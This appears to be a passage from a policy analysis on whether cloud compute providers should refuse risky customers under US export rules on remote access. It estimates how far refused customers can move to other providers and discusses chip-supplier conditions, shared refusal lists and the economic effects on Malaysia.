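The price fall is small compared with the rise of about 70% between November 2025 and the end of October, and the figure comes from the index of a company that makes its money from trade in computing capacity. The comparison begins at the end of October, more than two weeks before BIS announced the rule. In between, Nvidia had reportedly begun to limit its buyers' Chinese business, and the Megaspeed scandal had alarmed lenders, so the rule may not have caused the whole fall. There is also no general glut. Stan cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive.

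Most of the displacement may not have happened yet. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until about 17 February to obtain a licence, so many of those customers are presumably still using the same chips. Some may then move to data centres in the United States, which the rule does not seem to cover, or accept capacity below the threshold.

Earlier restrictions pushed customers from one route to another. Parekh writes that renting abroad became the more popular way for Chinese developers to use Nvidia chips after the United States cracked down on smuggling about a year ago. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy chips. In October, before the rule, the US think tank Institute for Progress estimated that overseas data centres could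 supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. A rule that closed only one route would have achieved much less.

### Measured effects of cutting off criminal services

No study appears to have followed customers refused by compute providers. But researchers have measured what happens when hosting companies or the police cut off harmful online services.

In November 2008, two companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled much of the world's spam. Global spam fell by roughly two-thirds almost at once. By the second half of March 2009, the volume of spam reaching Google's filtering service had returned to its previous level. If the recovery was steady, the disconnection prevented about a third of the spam over four months, or 11% over a year.

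*Booting the Booters* (2019), by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, studies a different trade. Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. The study uses five years of attack records, mostly from decoy computers, and a statistical model to compare the number of attacks after each police action with the number expected without it. Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. An FBI operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with the closure of many booters at once, cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. If the effect had ended then, the operation would have prevented about 6% of a year's attacks.

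A campaign against Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum, had a more lasting effect. From September 2022, several internet companies withdrew the services that kept it online. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson report in *No Easy Way Out* (2024) that the forum had weeks of outages and then returned with about half its former activity and traffic.

None of these studies had a proper control group, so other events may explain some of the changes. The studies probably understate how much refusal can hinder a customer that needs a thousand connected chips, because their subjects needed only a few ordinary servers, which almost any host can supply. But they may overstate the benefit of delay, because a delay prevents the spam that would have been sent during it, while a developer who finishes a dangerous model four months late can still use it for years.

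The booter study is the most useful of the three for judging the objection because it compares closing one service with closing many in the same market. Closing many together achieved considerably more than closing one, which had little effect.

### What decides how far a customer can move

**Spare capacity and cluster size.** A customer that needs a single server can choose from many providers. Liquid Compute alone tracks more than 200 data-centre companies. Far fewer will have 1,024 connected chips free on a given day, and a customer that wants 20,000 may have to wait for a provider to build the cluster. B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks, so the wait could last most of a year.

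Copying a checkpoint to a new provider takes minutes or hours, but finding a cluster, negotiating a contract and adapting the training software can take weeks. Parler, which needed only ordinary web hosting, not AI chips, took about a month to restore normal service after AWS suspended it. A customer refused before it starts work loses only the time it spends looking for another provider.

If the company in the worked example had to pay the advertised rate of $3.53 per chip-hour instead of $3, its order would cost about $1.2 million (18%) more. A start-up with a fixed budget might have to train a smaller model, while a government-backed company would hardly be affected. Higher prices are therefore more likely to stop poor customers than dangerous ones.

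A refused customer has no reason to tell the next provider about the refusal, but any provider can ask on its application form: "Has another provider refused, suspended or terminated your service in the past two years, and why?" An honest company can give an innocent reason, such as a slow company registry in its country. If a company denies a refusal and the provider later learns of it, the provider has evidence of a false statement. Asking takes almost no effort and raises none of the legal problems of a shared list, although a determined liar will often go undetected.

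### Estimating the share of harm that refusal prevents

The earlier decision rule used *r* for the share of a bad customer's harm that refusal prevents, and tried values of 50% and 5%. The factors above allow a more careful estimate. Let:

- *m* be the chance that the refused customer finds a replacement
- *d* be the share of the harm that delay, higher prices or a smaller cluster prevents even then

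If the customer finds no replacement, refusal prevents all the harm. If it does find one, refusal prevents only *d*. On average:

- *r* = (1 − *m*) + *md*, or 1 − *m*(1 − *d*)

The table gives a central estimate for each customer, with a range in brackets. The first three rows assume that only one provider refuses.

| Customer | *m* | *d* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server of eight H100s | 97% (90–100%) | 2% (0–5%) | 5% (0–15%) |
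| The worked example, 1,024 H100s | 80% (70–95%) | 10% (5–20%) | 28% (10–44%) |
| A very large customer, 20,000 B300s | 50% (30–80%) | 20% (10–40%) | 60% (28–82%) |
| The same very large customer, if every provider must refuse | 15% (5–40%) | 30% (20–50%) | 90% (68–98%) |

The values of *m* and *d* are judgements, not measurements. The estimate for one server is just below the 6% and 11% calculated from the booter and spam cases. The estimates for the very large customer rest mainly on the long wait for new chips, so they would fall quickly if supply improved. They also assume that the customer needs all its chips in one place. If it wants the chips to run thousands of separate copies of a finished model, it could spread the work among small providers, and *r* would be closer to the figure for one server.

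The earlier figures were $7 million for the loss from refusing an honest customer and $500 million for the harm from a bad one. With an *r* of 28%, the threshold is 7 ÷ (7 + 0.28 × 500), or 4.8%. The neocloud should refuse the company in the worked example if it thinks the chance of serious misuse is above about 5% and it has no better option, such as a cap.

The earlier calculation understated the case for refusal because it lowered *r* from 50% to 5% but left the loss from refusing an honest customer at $7 million. A customer that can easily rent elsewhere loses much less when wrongly refused. If that loss also fell by nine-tenths, to $0.7 million, the threshold would be 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 25), or 2.7%, the same as before. The loss will not usually fall that far, because the provider may have idle chips and the customer still has to search. But the objection leaves out that easy displacement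 reduces the loss from mistaken refusals as well as making correct ones less effective.

### One rule for all providers

A rule that binds every provider answers most of the objection. The careful neocloud would not lose the order to a careless rival, because the rival would have to ask the same questions. In the table, the very large customer's chance of finding a replacement falls from 50% to 15% under such a rule.

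The United States has part of such a rule, but the November rule applies only to customers from China and the other D:5 countries. The Remote Access Security Act could extend controls to other foreign customers, though not to American ones. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that implementing the act would require more KYC-style checks.

A common rule also makes mistakes worse. A company that one neocloud wrongly refuses can go to another, but it may have nowhere to go if the whole industry uses the same test. The rule should therefore include a right of appeal. It should also exempt small customers, because refusing somebody a single server prevents almost nothing. A sensible minimum rule might bar providers from supplying more than a modest amount of computing power, such as the 128 H100s in the worked example, to a company whose ownership they cannot confirm. Providers could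 still refuse customers for ordinary commercial reasons.

Even a perfect American rule would not reach every cloud provider. A provider in China that uses Chinese chips needs nothing from the United States, though it may have little capacity to spare.

### Conditions set by chip suppliers

Nvidia can impose conditions faster than any government because almost every neocloud needs its chips. In early November its sales staff told data-centre operators to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*, summarising the Financial Times. Nvidia does not appear to have put the policy in an official document.

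Companies that sell Nvidia's chips went further after the November rule. As Stan reported, two people told CNBC that sellers were refusing to supply neoclouds that would rent any capacity to Chinese companies. Faisal (2026), relying on The Information, reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that Nvidia has since begun asking neoclouds for lists of their customers, and how much capacity each needs, before it allocates chips. Nvidia has not published this requirement either.

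These conditions make displacement harder, since a neocloud that takes on customers that other providers rejected may get no more chips. But a percentage limit is a crude test. A neocloud with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to one Chinese developer and pass Nvidia's test, although this is more than six times the BIS threshold. A neocloud with 600 H100s that rented them all to Chinese retailers would fail Nvidia's test while staying below the threshold. The sellers' ban has no minimum, so it would exclude a Chinese company that wanted one server for a customer-service chatbot.

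There are other reasons not to leave the matter to suppliers. A neocloud that is told of a rule only by a salesman has nothing in writing to show its customer or its lawyers, and no obvious person to appeal to. Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave, so other neoclouds have reason to worry about giving Nvidia their customer lists. Competition authorities may object if a company with Nvidia's market share tells its buyers whom they can serve. A supplier with assets in China could also face the kind of lawsuit described in the liability section.

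Written conditions would remove some of these problems. They should name the companies they cover, exempt small amounts, and specify what evidence satisfies them. If a supplier's real reason is US export law, the simplest condition would require the neocloud to comply with that law and prove it.

### Shared lists of refused customers

Providers could tell each other whom they have refused, so that a rival would know about the refusal when the customer applied. US banks already do something similar. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects them from liability for sharing information about suspected money laundering and terrorism with each other, if they register with FinCEN and meet the other conditions. Compute providers have no such protection for sharing refusals.

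Antitrust law generally lets competitors exchange some facts about fraud, but an agreement to refuse every customer on a shared list could be an illegal boycott. The risk is greatest if the largest cloud providers take part, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold well over half the market. Each provider should therefore decide for itself whether to serve a listed customer, and the list should contain no prices, order sizes or business plans.

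A provider that falsely tells its rivals that a company is a criminal front could badly damage that company and be sued for defamation. American and English law give some protection to honest statements between businesses with a shared interest in the subject, but a provider can lose that protection by acting maliciously or, in many American states, recklessly. Saying that "the company supplied a forged share register on 3 March" is much safer than calling it a "high-risk customer", provided the register really was forged.

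**Privacy.** European data protection law covers the names of a company's directors and beneficial owners. Providers would need a lawful reason to share them, would have to keep them accurate, and would normally have to let the people named see their entries.

Neither a flag from the first check nor a failed second review is a good enough reason to put a company on a list that could shut it out of the market. In the earlier base-rate example, a list of everyone flagged by the first check would include 99 honest companies, and a list of those that failed a second review would still include about ten.

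Cifas, a British fraud database, offers a better one. Its members can record a person or company only if they have clear evidence of fraud, strong enough to take to the police, and people can challenge their entries. A list for compute providers could work in a similar way:

- It would accept adverse findings only. A company that failed to produce a document would never appear on it.
- Each entry would state the fact and the date, and identify the evidence behind it.
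- The provider would tell the customer about the entry, unless the law required secrecy, and an independent operator would decide disputes.
- Entries would expire after a year or two unless the provider had new evidence.
- No member would have to refuse anyone because of an entry.

A shared list of refused customers would catch few people, because a dishonest customer can return under a new company name. Providers would have to search for owners as well as companies, which makes privacy harder to protect. A list might still be worth having for very large customers, who are fewer and less able to hide.

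### Agreements between governments

A refused customer can also move to a country with weaker rules. Malaysia has required permits to export US AI chips since July 2025, but it does not make data centres there disclose who uses their chips (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The permits can help keep chips from reaching China but do little about customers who log in from there.

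Governments could agree on a common threshold and on what a provider must find out before exceeding it. They could also share information about refused customers and each warn its own providers, so that competitors would not have to exchange the information themselves. Malaysia did something similar when it sent a published US list to every operator and advised them not to serve Megaspeed and the six other companies listed.

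Cooperation is harder in practice. Teoh also reports that the Singapore authorities said they had received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in a 2025 investigation into Megaspeed and other companies. Each country also has a reason to be slightly laxer than its neighbours, because data centres bring investment. The United States has threatened trade penalties against countries that tolerate evasion, which may secure compliance but probably won't make those countries more willing to share intelligence. A government could also use a common list against political opponents or foreign competitors, so each entry needs published reasons or an independent check.

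### The effects on Malaysia

Malaysia is an example of how much wide refusal can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Teoh cites industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2% of the national total.

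By 13 November, three days before BIS announced the rule, about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled, bankers told Teoh. They expected delays of up to six months. One banker said that once the United States investigates a company, "no lender will touch you". YTL Power, whose data centres had drawn attention over Megaspeed, had lost an eighth of its market value in a week.

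After the rule, a property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. A former manager of a Malaysian project, speaking anonymously from Shanghai, guessed that up to half of the future capacity that operators in South-East Asia had signed for might never appear. He also said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity mainly to lock in the price, so some of that capacity may have been speculative anyway.

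Some operators will lose more than others. Malaysian data centres also run social media and online shopping services, whose recommender systems the rule exempts. Operators with American or European customers may gain if their competitors withdraw. Operators that borrowed to build for a single Chinese tenant are the worst placed. They can try to rent to US companies instead, but many other Asian data centres are now looking for the same customers.

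These losses don't make the rule a mistake, but anyone deciding whether to refuse a whole class of customers should count them. A calculation that includes only the provider, the customer and the victims of misuse omits these losses.

### Does wide refusal help Chinese chips and clouds?

Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that a blanket ban on Chinese customers would push China towards building its own capacity. Tencent's president has since told investors that in the longer run all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips, and that the industry was progressing very fast. Every Chinese order that a Malaysian neocloud refuses could become revenue for Huawei, which would use it to design better chips. Chinese clouds might then offer those chips to customers in other countries who were tired of American rules. Alibaba, which already makes its own chips, announced plans in September for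 large data-centre investments in China and abroad.

If that happened, US providers would lose business and US regulators would lose the ability to cut anyone off. This would happen more slowly than a customer moving from one neocloud to another, but it would be much harder to reverse.

The usual reply is that China cannot make enough chips to replace what it is losing. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the 6.89 million or so expected for the United States. Parekh's comparison is less extreme, with Nvidia's chips supplying more than 25 times as much AI computing power as Huawei's this year. On any of these figures, a Chinese developer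 that loses 20,000 rented B300s will struggle to replace them at home soon.

China was also trying to replace American chips before November. Parekh notes that Beijing had been blocking imports from Nvidia and pressing companies to buy Chinese products. The refusals may have added less to Huawei's sales than assumed in the argument, because some of those orders would have gone to Huawei eventually.

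The reply is persuasive for the next year or two and weaker after that. Production estimates for 2026 don't show how quickly a company with a guaranteed market will improve, and Feith's argument is part of a case for keeping the controls tight. Both sides could be right, because wide refusal may delay Chinese developers now and leave them less dependent on American chips later. Governments have to judge whether the delay justifies that later loss of dependence.

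A provider deciding about one customer can mostly ignore the effect on China's chip industry. When the neocloud in the worked example declines a company that will not name its owners, that effect is negligible, even if the owners turn out to be Chinese.
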